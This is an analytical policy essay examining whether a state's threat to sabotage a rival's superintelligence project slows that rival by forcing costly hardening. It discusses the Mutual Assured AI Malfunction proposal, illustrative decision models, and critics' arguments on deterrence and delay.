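# Slowing a rival's AI programme by making it defend against sabotage

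## The argument in outline, and the terms it uses

A state that fears a rival's work on artificial intelligence can threaten to sabotage it. In the essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (22 September 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that the threat alone holds the rival back. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Khoja does technical and policy research there. They reasoned that a state that takes the threat seriously must spend resources protecting its project "even if sabotage was not carried out", which leaves less for research.

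The project is an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state is racing when it develops AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive lead over other states. The racer is the state whose project is under threat, and the threatener is the state that signals it may sabotage that project. Sabotage means deliberately disabling or degrading the project by any means, from covert interference to military strikes. Hardening means making sabotage more difficult, for example by isolating the project from outside networks, vetting staff, dispersing the work over several sites, or burying those sites or protecting them with air defences.

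The argument makes three claims, and any one of them could be true even if the others are false. The burden claim is that hardening a project against sabotage takes enough money, labour and time to slow it. The discouragement claim is that a state which foresees this burden becomes less willing to race. The intent claim is that a racer confirms to the threatener that it has hostile intentions if it hardens its project while rejecting transparency and talks.

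Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, objected that even a credible threat might not stop a rival, and the analyst David Abecassis argued that sabotage would cost a dedicated racer too little to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja made the cost claim in reply. They supposed, for the sake of argument, that the rival would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences, and argued that even this rival would have to pay for hardening. The cost claim therefore applies to a state that the threat has failed to deter. Their own view is that in practice no state would persist if it foresaw the full response, which includes repeated interventions by other states as well as the cost of hardening. The discouragement claim concerns only the cost of hardening, so it is narrower than their whole case for deterrence.

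### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

The fear starts with military power. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. It might even undermine nuclear deterrence, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could strike back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes analysts' views that AI might do this by finding an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible. Promises of good behaviour would do little to ease the fear. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

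A rival also has a motive to interfere if the racer might lose control of what it builds. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a racer that keeps control of a superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security, while one that loses control endangers every state, including itself.

Speed makes both dangers worse. American and Chinese AI capabilities may be only months apart, and a gap that small would hardly justify sabotage if it stayed constant. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that it could widen abruptly through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors autonomously rather than assisting human researchers as they do today. Abecassis thinks a recursion could run its course in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the interval between a recursion and superintelligence at months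 to years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also treats months to years as the plausible middle case in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. A very fast recursion, it argues, would catch China unawares, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

The value of a delay depends on how one state would come to dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in capability would give one state control over the rest. Dominance may depend instead on how far ahead a state is. In their illustration, a state whose AI has reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one only slightly behind. If that is right, a threat that delays the racer by some months could be valuable even if it doesn't stop the racer's programme, because the threatener can use those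 months to close the gap.

Several writers doubt that governments will be afraid enough to act. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that superintelligence would not necessarily lead to world domination, and that states may not regard AI advances as threats that warrant military action. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. There is some recent evidence of official alarm. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But a government can worry about its power grid without expecting to lose its independence, and only fear of losing its independence would explain a threat against another nuclear power's data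 centres.

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Rendall and colleagues warn that the possibility alone of taking over the world through superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race. They see little sign so far that China is bent on such a race, and they worry that American racing could provoke one. Kluth writes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, that each side is bound to assume the other would cheat on an agreement to slow down.

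Hardening fits the pattern closely. A government may put guards, walls and air defences around a data centre because it fears theft or attack. The same measures take away a rival's means of stopping the work inside, whatever the government intended.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The claim about hardening is part of a larger proposal. In March 2025 Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear stand-off.

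MAIM is partly a prediction that powerful states will threaten to sabotage a project they regard as a danger to their survival, whether or not anyone recommends it. It is also advice meant to make this behaviour more orderly. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, to accept transparency and verification, and to avoid hardening that a rival could read as a drastic escalation. The Center for AI Safety adds that states should build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to grow into a wider conflict.

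An escalation ladder is a list of responses ordered by severity. In MAIM, it runs from espionage through covert cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to open hostilities. Each step up shows that the threatener is more alarmed and willing to go further, so a racer that foresees the later steps can stop before the severe ones come.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose directing the most severe threats at especially dangerous activities, above all an intelligence recursion. A racer might then give up only the recursion and keep the rest of its programme. They would count this as a gain, since one purpose of the threat is to push the racer towards less risky methods.

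The ladder complicates the phrase "even if sabotage was not carried out". A threatener could only announce its intentions, or it could carry out minor covert interference and threaten a strike that never comes. Hardening might follow in either case, but in the second the racer has already suffered some sabotage, so any delay could come from the interference as well as the threat. Evidence for the cost claim has to separate these effects.

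### Denial, punishment and cost imposition

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. A ticket barrier at a railway station works this way, because someone without a ticket expects not to get through. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act itself. Where there are no barriers, a passenger can easily board without a ticket but risks a fine of twenty times the fare.

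MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM the threatener disables a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say MAIM needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. However, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular statement of the proposal in TIME, says a destabilising AI project "will provoke retaliation", which is the language of punishment.

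Successful hardening weakens a threat of denial, because it makes sabotage less likely to work, but it may do nothing about a threat of punishment. Burying a racer's data centre does not protect the ports, banks or power stations that a rival could attack instead.

Neither form of deterrence quite describes a racer that continues its programme and spends resources on defending it. Strategists call this cost imposition, which means acting so that a rival spends resources on a response that harms you less than its preferred use of them. Mahnken (2014), in *Cost-Imposing Strategies*, a primer for the Center for a New American Security, treated it as one of several strategies for peacetime competition. Ekman, a US Air Force colonel, described the aim in *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China* as a "hardship differential" in favour of the state that makes the first move. Ekman added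 that this state must correctly predict its rival's response and accurately count both its own spending and any loss of security that does not show up in a budget.

Military analysts have turned the idea into a ratio. *Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions*, a study of how one side's new weapons force the other to respond, divides the rival's spending by the imposer's:

cost-imposition ratio = rival's cost of restoring its original effectiveness ÷ imposer's cost of the action

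Suppose, with invented figures, that a threatener spends $1 billion on forces able to sabotage data centres and the racer spends $5 billion on protection against them. The ratio is five, which counts as a good result for the threatener, but it doesn't measure delay. It would be five whether the racer lost a year or no time at all.

Accounts of cost imposition also differ about its purpose, and the difference matches the one between the cost claim and the discouragement claim. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, says the purpose is to convince a competitor that further competition costs too much and that accommodation is the better choice. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken discusses revealing a military capability to provoke a competitor into spending on countermeasures, possibly while it only partly understands what it faces. The competitor keeps its goal but wastes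 some of its money. Mahnken's account comes closest to the bare threat that Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

The argument also seems to create a tension over how clearly the threatener should speak. Hendrycks and Khoja favour clarity about the escalation ladder, though they also defend some deliberate ambiguity. If the threat is clearly against recursion, the racer knows what to avoid. A vague threat could make the racer use more of its resources by guarding against every kind of attack at once, but the racer would be less sure how to stay safe.

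### Stopping, slowing and paying

A threat of sabotage can lead to three outcomes that are easily confused. The racer may be deterred, and give up its bid for a decisive lead or never begin one. It may race more slowly, and still reach superintelligence but later. Or it may spend more without losing any time.

A hypothetical budget shows how the last two can differ. Suppose a racer has $100 billion a year for its project and needs to spend $10 billion of it on hardening. If the total is fixed, research falls to $90 billion and the work probably slows. If the government adds $10 billion, research keeps its $100 billion and the project need not finish later. But hardening could still delay the project even if extra money covers its full cost, because vetting takes engineers away from their work while they wait for clearance, and isolation from networks can make ordinary tasks slower.

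Hendrycks and Khoja lean towards the view that the delay would be real. They write that protecting AI development against all its current weaknesses would take significant time and effort and would "trade off heavily with competitiveness". They point to lax security at most AI laboratories, fragile supply chains for AI hardware, and data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. These are good reasons to expect full hardening to take a lot of work, but they don't show how long the delay would be, and Hendrycks and Khoja give no estimate in months. A racer might also choose partial hardening, which would take less time and effort but leave some of the weaknesses in place.

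The last of the three outcomes is the worst for the threatener, because superintelligence arrives on the original date and the project is better protected than it was before the threat. By Ekman's standard, the threatener might still claim success because the racer spent more on security, so a rise in the racer's security budget is weak evidence that the threat has worked.

### The exact form of the intent claim

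The intent claim concerns a racer that hardens its development while "shrugging off demands for transparency and negotiations", after the threatener has already taken intermediate steps up the ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja write that other states would then have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions", but they do not say that hardening by itself reveals hostility.

Hardening alone could not mean that within their own strategy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to guard model weights as carefully as classified intelligence, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Model weights are the numbers that store what an AI system has learned in training. A state that followed this advice would be hardening its project and could still invite foreign inspectors in.

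A state that refuses to harden its project leaves it open to sabotage, which is roughly the condition MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain "visible and vulnerable to each other". Such a state may be trying to reassure its rivals, or it may not believe the threat or may think protection too expensive. None of these motives is a sign of belligerence. A state that turns down talks but leaves its data centres exposed also does not meet the conditions of the intent claim.

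Hendrycks and Khoja hold that once a racer has met these conditions, other states "could then justifiably consider sober next steps", but they don't specify the steps. These could be severe, because the escalation ladder ends in open hostilities. A threatener that mistook a frightened racer for an aggressive one might therefore start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

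## The case that a threat slows a rival without being carried out

Hendrycks and Khoja's essay describes the mechanism in only a few sentences. The missing steps come from their other arguments and from the work of people who disagree with them.

### From the threat to the slowdown

The threatener first makes known what would provoke it, but it need not publish an exact threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that no rival seems keen to test where the line is. But they think a threshold can be too vague. A threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) would not influence anyone's behaviour, because people disagree about what counts as AGI. A threshold that is loosely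 defined at first can work if the two sides keep talking, and mild early interference can show a rival that it has crossed a line.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States use a similar mixture of a detailed, largely classified plan for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. The aim is to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, which is the reverse of the threatener's aim.

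The threatener can state clearly what would trigger an attack without revealing the method. The racer then knows which activity to avoid, but not which attack to expect if it goes ahead. This partly settles whether the threatener should speak plainly or vaguely.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists several possible attacks, including poisoned training data planted on the internet, interference with a data centre's power supply, interference with chip manufacturing, and physical attacks on data centres. These attacks have little in common, so a defence against one may not protect against another. A racer that buries its data centre and isolates it from outside networks is still exposed to poisoned data and to interference with its chip supply. To be safe, it has to guard against every method, because the threatener needs only one that works.

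A threatener also has a reason not to carry out its threat, because an attack shows the racer which weakness to repair. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that states will run out of ways to sabotage each other as they use up the existing ones and strengthen their defences.

Protection then competes with research for money, time and staff. Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a commentary on the original MAIM proposal, makes this point against an American crash programme. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a government programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, as Rendall and colleagues recount. Hendrycks replied that rivals would easily find the programme's data centres and sabotage them. He also wrote that many researchers at American laboratories have family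 or backgrounds in rival countries, and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. A project that turns these people away loses their work permanently, which is worse than losing a few months while they wait for approval.

The racer has three choices. It can leave its project exposed and gamble that no attack will come or succeed. It can protect the project and accept slower progress. Or it can bargain, accepting limits on its work or inspections in return for an end to the threat. In the last two cases, the threatener gains something without attacking. The bargain matters a great deal to Hendrycks and Khoja, who think states will not rush to accept inspection of their data centres without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage is one.

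*AI Security Priorities* suggests a way out that this list omits, which is that a racer might threaten the saboteur in return, for example with economic sanctions, and carry on at full speed without much protection. The threat of sabotage slows the racer only if such counter-threats fail. Sanctions might well fail against a state that believes its survival is at stake, since it would probably accept them as the lesser harm. A counter-threat of military retaliation would be harder to ignore.

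### A model of the racer's decision

A small model with illustrative numbers shows when the mechanism works. Suppose winning the race is worth V = 100 to the racer, racing costs 20, and holding back is worth 30. The racer expects the threatener to attempt sabotage if it races. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 against an unhardened project and 0.2 against a hardened one. If it succeeds, the racer wins nothing and still bears its costs, so:

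expected payoff from racing = (1 − probability that sabotage succeeds) × V − 20 − cost of hardening

| Value of winning | Threat | Hardening | Calculation | Payoff from racing | Racer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | None | 100 − 20 | 80 | Race |
| 100 | Yes | None possible | 0.4 × 100 − 20 | 20 | Hold back |
| 100 | Yes | Costs 15 | 0.8 × 100 − 20 − 15 | 45 | Harden and race |
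| 100 | Yes | Costs 35 | 0.8 × 100 − 20 − 35 | 25 | Hold back |
| 200 | Yes | Costs 35 | 0.8 × 200 − 20 − 35 | 105 | Harden and race |

Without a threat, the racer gains 80 by racing and only 30 by holding back, so it races. If someone threatens it and it cannot protect itself, its payoff from racing falls to 20, so it holds back. In this case the threat alone stops the racer, without any hardening.

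When hardening costs 15, the racer hardens its project and continues. This is the case that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, in which a racer persists but has less left for research. The model does not include time, so it cannot show whether the project finishes later, or by how much. The option to harden at this cost also leaves the threatener worse off, because the racer would otherwise have stopped, and hardening raises its chance of surviving sabotage from 40 to 80 per cent.

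When hardening costs 35, racing is worth 25 and the racer prefers the 30 it gets from holding back. This is the purest case of the discouragement claim, because nobody spends anything on hardening and nobody attacks. The racer hardens and keeps racing if hardening costs less than 30, and holds back if it costs more.

Doubling the value of winning to V = 200 reverses the result, because the racer then earns 105 even after paying 35 for hardening. This is why critics who think the stakes of superintelligence are enormous doubt that any such cost would stop a state. A much smaller increase is also enough. With hardening at 35, the racer continues once winning is worth slightly more than 106. A government could hardly estimate the value of superintelligence to a rival that precisely, so the threatener would not know in advance whether expensive hardening would end the race or only burden the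 rival.

The figures in the table also depend on the racer expecting an attack. If it instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the threatener is bluffing, its estimated chance of losing the project falls to 0.3 without hardening and 0.1 with it. Racing unprotected is then worth 50, while racing with hardening that costs 35 is worth only 35. The racer therefore works at full speed without hardening, and a threat that is never carried out does not slow it. If hardening cost 15, the racer would still harden, because a protected race would be worth 55.

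Expensive hardening therefore helps the threatener only if the racer takes the threat seriously. A racer that doubts the threat may decide that protection isn't worth the expense. With these numbers, and hardening at 35, the racer gives up only if it puts the chance of an attack above about 83 per cent. The lower steps of the escalation ladder could reduce such doubts. *Against racing to AGI* raises the same difficulty, arguing that the leaders on each side must already believe their projects face a real risk of sabotage. They will believe this only if they think their rivals see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to dominance. In a crisis, someone may still not have understood this.

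The value of holding back is just as uncertain. The model fixes it at 30, but it depends on what the threatener does with its own AI programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use illustrative payoffs in which a state that holds back receives 3 if its rival does the same and 0 if its rival races. If both race, each receives 1. They began with higher values for racing but lowered them because of the risk of catastrophe and because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A racer that expects the threatener to keep racing might value holding back at 10 instead of 30. It would then harden and race even if hardening reduced its payoff by 35, because the remaining 25 is more than 10. A threatener that wants the racer to stop therefore has to offer assurance that it will hold back too. Mutual threats could provide this assurance, because they slow both sides.

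### Directing the threat at an intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja propose aiming the most severe threats at an intelligence recursion, partly because they think a state could lose control of the resulting AI. They expect even allies of the state pursuing recursion to be gravely concerned about this risk. A threat against recursion might therefore attract more support, and seem more believable, than a threat against AI research in general.

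The model can include this choice of method. Suppose the 100 is what the racer gains from recursion, and that the racer also has a slower route on which people continue to direct the research. Winning by the slower route is worth 70, and the threatener promises not to sabotage that route, so it yields 70 − 20 = 50. Without a threat, the racer chooses recursion, which yields 80. Under a threat aimed only at recursion, the racer can get at most 45 from recursion, even if hardening is cheap, so it takes the slower route and has no need to harden.

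A threat against both routes can have a worse result. The slower route would yield only 8 without protection and 21 with hardening that costs 15, while the recursion with the same hardening would still yield 45. Since the racer faces the same threat either way, it would harden its project and choose the recursion, which is the dangerous method. If hardening cost 35, a threat against both routes would stop the racer completely. A threatener that felt sure of the high cost might therefore prefer to threaten both, but one that was unsure would be taking a considerable risk.

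The case is strongest for a racer that will not stop. Suppose winning is worth twice as much by either route, and hardening reduces the payoff from recursion by 35. The slower route then yields 120 and hardened recursion yields 105, so the threat makes the racer switch to the slower route, even though it could never have made the racer give up. But the margin is narrow, and if hardening reduced the payoff by only 15, hardened recursion would yield 125 and the racer would choose it.

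All of this requires the threatener to recognise a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation on their own. But a project could move towards that point gradually. Rendall and colleagues think we may already be seeing the early stages of self-reinforcing progress, because AI coding agents have taken on a crucial role in AI engineering. A racer could let AI systems make nearly every decision, keep a few people to approve those decisions, and claim to be on the permitted route.

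Outsiders would have trouble checking such a claim. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its abilities are often inaccurate. A reader commenting under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* wrote that another state could hardly tell whether a cluster of computers in a mine was still trying to match an ordinary chatbot or had started making discoveries beyond human researchers. If the state making the threat cannot tell the two routes apart, its rival can put little trust in its promise to spare the slower one, and has a reason to protect both.

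The slower route might still lead to superintelligence eventually. *Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage, or the threat of it, could hold back the most advanced projects for a while but is unlikely to halt progress permanently. Algorithms and chips can improve without one huge cluster of computers in one place. As they improve, and as researchers learn to train AI on computers spread over many sites, large data centres may become unnecessary, and threats against them would then lose much of their force. The threatening state would have gained time, but it or both states would have to put that time to use.

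### The "Threat of Sabotage" regime

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They describe four ways governments might respond to the technology. In one, "Threat of Sabotage", which closely resembles MAIM, the great powers threaten to interfere with any AI development they consider dangerous. Some sabotage may occur, but Barnett and Scher think the threat alone could be enough to keep progress slow, because states would police themselves and avoid provocative projects. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter likewise suggests that the threat of intervention alone could deter a destabilising project.

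Neither source demonstrates that a threat alone slows a rival. Barnett and Scher mention attacks on the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea, but all three cases involved actual sabotage. The examples are evidence that states are sometimes willing and able to interfere with a rival's weapons programme, but they can't be used to separate the effect of a threat from the effect of an attack.

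In Barnett and Scher's regime, states go slowly because they avoid activities that would provoke sabotage, whereas the determined rival in Hendrycks and Khoja's case carries on but loses speed because it is busy protecting itself. Heavy spending on protection would damage Barnett and Scher's regime, which depends on projects remaining open to sabotage. Security would have to be strong enough to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for states to watch and disable each other's projects.

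Their regime also has a condition about time. Breakout time is the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the level of AI that its rivals will tolerate. The threatener has to notice the attempt and stop it before then:

time to detect + time to sabotage < breakout time

Hardening affects both sides of this inequality. Suppose a threatener needs two months to detect a recursion and one month to disable it, while the racer needs six months to break out. The threatener has three months to spare. If the racer then hardens its project, delaying its own work by two months and adding four months to the time the threatener needs, breakout takes eight months, and detection and sabotage take seven. The threatener has slowed its rival but now has only one month to spare. Hardening would give the threatener more time to spare only if it delayed the racer by more than it delayed the threatener.

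Barnett and Scher think visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high today, because training the most advanced AI requires many thousands of specialised chips. They caution that this could change, because rivals might get no early warning if a racer could reach a dangerous capability with a little further training on an existing system.

Barnett and Scher suggest several ways to keep the regime stable. States could let each other monitor AI projects, as the Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly over one another's territory to observe military activity. They could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as the signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty destroyed some of their own warships. If AI systems could already automate AI research, breakout might be quick even with few chips, and states might have to delete those systems. Barnett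 and Scher admit that the deletion would be difficult to verify.

By this stage the regime looks much like an arms control agreement, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. The arrangement most likely to last relies heavily on inspection and negotiated limits. That fits their hope that deterrence will lead to cooperation, but it weakens the idea that a threat alone could hold rivals back for long.

Barnett and Scher do not endorse the regime. They rate its risk of war as high, compared with medium if governments continue to leave AI mostly to private companies, but they rate its risks of misuse and of losing control of AI as lower than on that course. They are considerably uncertain about whether the regime would arise or be stable. They also note that, even if the great powers stopped fearing each other, countries under the regime could still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons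 and build something they cannot control.

### Whether proponents want a racer to harden

In their original proposal of March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called it unwise to harden AI projects against sabotage, and wanted states to reach understandings not to do so. Their model was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. A state with a very good missile shield would have less to fear from retaliation, and might be more willing to strike first. By staying vulnerable, each side gave the other some assurance that it would not strike first. The proposal argues that data centres should likewise remain open to sabotage, so that no state can safely make a bid for dominance.

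Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja counted it as a benefit of the threat that the rival bears the expense of hardening against sabotage. It seems odd to welcome that expense after asking the rival not to harden.

The two positions are easier to reconcile as a ranking. Proponents would most like the racer to hold back and leave its project open to inspection and sabotage. If it races anyway, they would rather that protection were expensive than cheap. Hendrycks and Khoja welcome the expense only as a burden on a racer that has already rejected their preferred outcome. In a March 2025 commentary, Hendrycks also used the expense as a reason for the United States not to begin a crash programme.

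Some hardening is also compatible with the preferred outcome. RAND ranks the protection of AI model weights on a scale from SL1, which keeps out amateurs, to SL5, which keeps out the most capable states. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* gives priority to SL3 or SL4, which it describes as security against non-state actors and insiders, and calls SL5 a daunting and arguably much less crucial goal. One reader understood the plan to mean that China and the United States should deliberately leave themselves open to sabotage. Barnett and Scher raise the more specific idea of an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Such a ban would still allow staff vetting and ordinary computer security, and satellites or inspectors might be able to detect some violations.

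The ABM analogy is weaker where the two sides are unequal. Each superpower accepted vulnerability in exchange for the other's. A state with little AI of its own has few projects to expose, so it can offer a strong racer little in return for leaving data centres unprotected. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country like Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Effective hardening could take that hope away.

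The ranking removes the contradiction, but it doesn't establish that costly hardening is a good fallback. Whether it is depends on what the threatener would have done if the racer had left its project exposed. A bluffing threatener gains from hardening, because an exposed racer would have worked at full speed without being attacked. A threatener that was prepared to attack may lose. In the model, hardening cuts its chance of success from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, and the racer's expense only partly compensates for this. The threatener's losses may also outlast its gains, because the racer pays much of the cost of hardening while building its defences but keeps the protection afterwards.

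*Against racing to AGI* warns of a further danger. If AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, a rival trying to stop them would have only missile strikes left, which the paper calls a "dangerously unstable" situation. A state might wrongly believe that a particular data centre is training its rival's most advanced system, fire on it, and risk nuclear war. Hardening would thus remove the milder steps of escalation, which would have given the racing state much of its warning. Hendrycks and Khoja end their essay with a similar warning that an opaque and heavily hardened race would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation.

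The reconciliation therefore only partly succeeds. A threatener could reasonably welcome hardening if it delayed the racer long enough for the threatener to catch up or negotiate while it still had milder means of sabotage. If hardening delays the racer by only a few weeks, the threatener will have lost those means and gained little.

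## The case that the threat is too weak to change a rival's course

Most critics of MAIM have attacked its largest claim, that the threat of sabotage can keep states from building superintelligence. An objection can refute that claim without refuting the burden claim, that having to defend against sabotage slows a rival's programme.

### Sabotage that only delays

David Abecassis set out one such objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher also work. The paper draws on earlier research to list seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a line that the threatener can monitor and explain clearly. The target must believe that the threatener is both able and willing to act. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the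 target must pay some attention to possible gains and losses when it decides.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do enough harm to change a rival's course. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips differ in design and have different operators, so defenders would probably stop a similar weapon before it reached most of them, if necessary by turning off the power. It would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with missiles and drones, and a government would find it harder to order an open attack than a covert one.

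Abecassis also cites two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act as governments. The American and Chinese sides often covertly sabotage each other's projects, which slow down but continue. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberwarfare or even military strikes halted AI development, though he admits that the sample is small. Games are also weak evidence on this point because someone has to decide how much damage each attack does.

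He argues that if sabotage only delays a project, it cannot deter a state that expects the winner to dominate the world permanently and the loser to be subjugated or destroyed. Deterring such a state would require threatening something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and he considers this deterrence by punishment more likely to escalate. He acknowledges that governments often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might put them off even when the gamble looks worthwhile on average. But fear or ambition could make leaders take risks that they would normally refuse.

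Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They hope it will hold off dangerous projects "for some years", until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. Since they also value slowing a racer that nobody can deter, they concede much of Abecassis's point.

Abecassis may also understate how serious delay is. A racer that leads by six months and loses a year to sabotage falls behind. If it believes that second place means subjugation, that delay could be almost as bad as losing the project. But if both sides suffered similar sabotage, as they do in the exercises, their relative positions might hardly change.

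None of this refutes the burden claim, which already assumes that the racer continues. A racer that expects sabotage to delay it by a year has a reason to spend something on prevention. How much it should spend depends on how long the delay would be.

### How long strikes might delay a racer

A quantitative model of military strikes on AI hardware gives rough estimates of when a country could train a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence, with and without an attack. In the model, this becomes possible at a set level of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a new method achieves the same result with half the calculation, the existing chips count for twice as much.

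The baseline without an attack divides a forecast of the world's computing hardware between countries. China has about 14 per cent now, but the model reduces this to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. Researchers need hardware for experiments, so software improves faster when there is more of it. An attack therefore both removes chips and slows the discovery of better methods.

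| What the attacker destroys | Effect on the racer |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the losses |
| Advanced chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less once most of the necessary chips are in place |
| Both | A similar peak delay, but the attack remains effective until later |
| Both, followed by 90 per cent of new compute every month | The longest delay |

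The model suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. The threatener would gain most from attacking chip factories early, but the evidence that might justify doing so would probably appear only later.

The racer can also recover some of the lost time by pooling its surviving hardware. In the model, the government gives 90% of the country's remaining compute, and of everything built afterwards, to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This almost cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip factories. If the attacker hits only the factories, the leading company can end up with more compute for research than it would have had in peacetime. So if China blockaded Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, to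 slow the American project, it could speed the project up instead.

The estimates could understate or overstate the threat's effect. They assume that the racer pays whatever it takes to keep building, but private investors might be reluctant to finance data centres that could be bombed. The model also leaves out attacks on researchers and corrupted training data. However, it does not show that an attacker could carry out these strikes. Even on cautious assumptions, the attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, some with several separate buildings. A pre-emptive Chinese attack on American compute would be almost impossible, and would damage the foreign chip supply that China depends on.

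The figures support Abecassis's view that sabotage delays a determined racer without stopping it. They also suggest that a threat alone could backfire. A government that takes the threat seriously might pool its hardware in advance, and if no attack came, the leading company would have gained compute and lost nothing.

### How much protection is worth

If an attack would cost a racer only a few years, the racer should not accept a delay of many years to guard against it. A simple calculation gives the limit:

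longest worthwhile delay from hardening = chance of an attack × reduction in its chance of success × delay from a successful attack

If hardening lowers an attack's chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent, as in the decision model described earlier, the reduction is 0.4.

| Chance of an attack | Delay from a successful attack | Calculation | Longest worthwhile delay from hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
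| 50% | 36 months | 0.5 × 0.4 × 36 | 7.2 months |
| 10% | 36 months | 0.1 × 0.4 × 36 | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 | 1.2 months |
| 10% | 6 months | 0.1 × 0.4 × 6 | 0.2 months |

The second row shows why a racer may slow down to protect itself against a threat it thinks improbable. Even if it puts the odds of the threat at one in ten, it would accept a delay of about six weeks to reduce the risk of losing three years. But if pooling its hardware would cut the loss to six months, it should accept a delay of only about a week.

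Even an improbable threat could make a racer spend a great deal on protection without slowing it at all. Suppose a project costs $100 billion a year, and losing a month is as bad for the racer as wasting a month's budget, about $8 billion. In the second row, protection that caused no delay would then be worth about $12 billion.

The calculation treats every month as equally valuable, which is wrong in a close race. A racer with a three-month lead might refuse any protection that takes seven months, because it would certainly lose its lead. The calculation also counts only lost time, and a government might spend more to save lives or avoid humiliation. The reduction of 0.4 is also a guess. It depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity, which *Against racing to AGI* treats as unknown.

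Even with these complications, the less damage an attack can do, the less a racer should give up to prevent it. The case that defence would be a heavy burden therefore cannot be much stronger than the case that sabotage is a serious threat. Anyone arguing that hardening would slow a rational racer by a year has to show that the racer expects sabotage to delay it by considerably more than a year.

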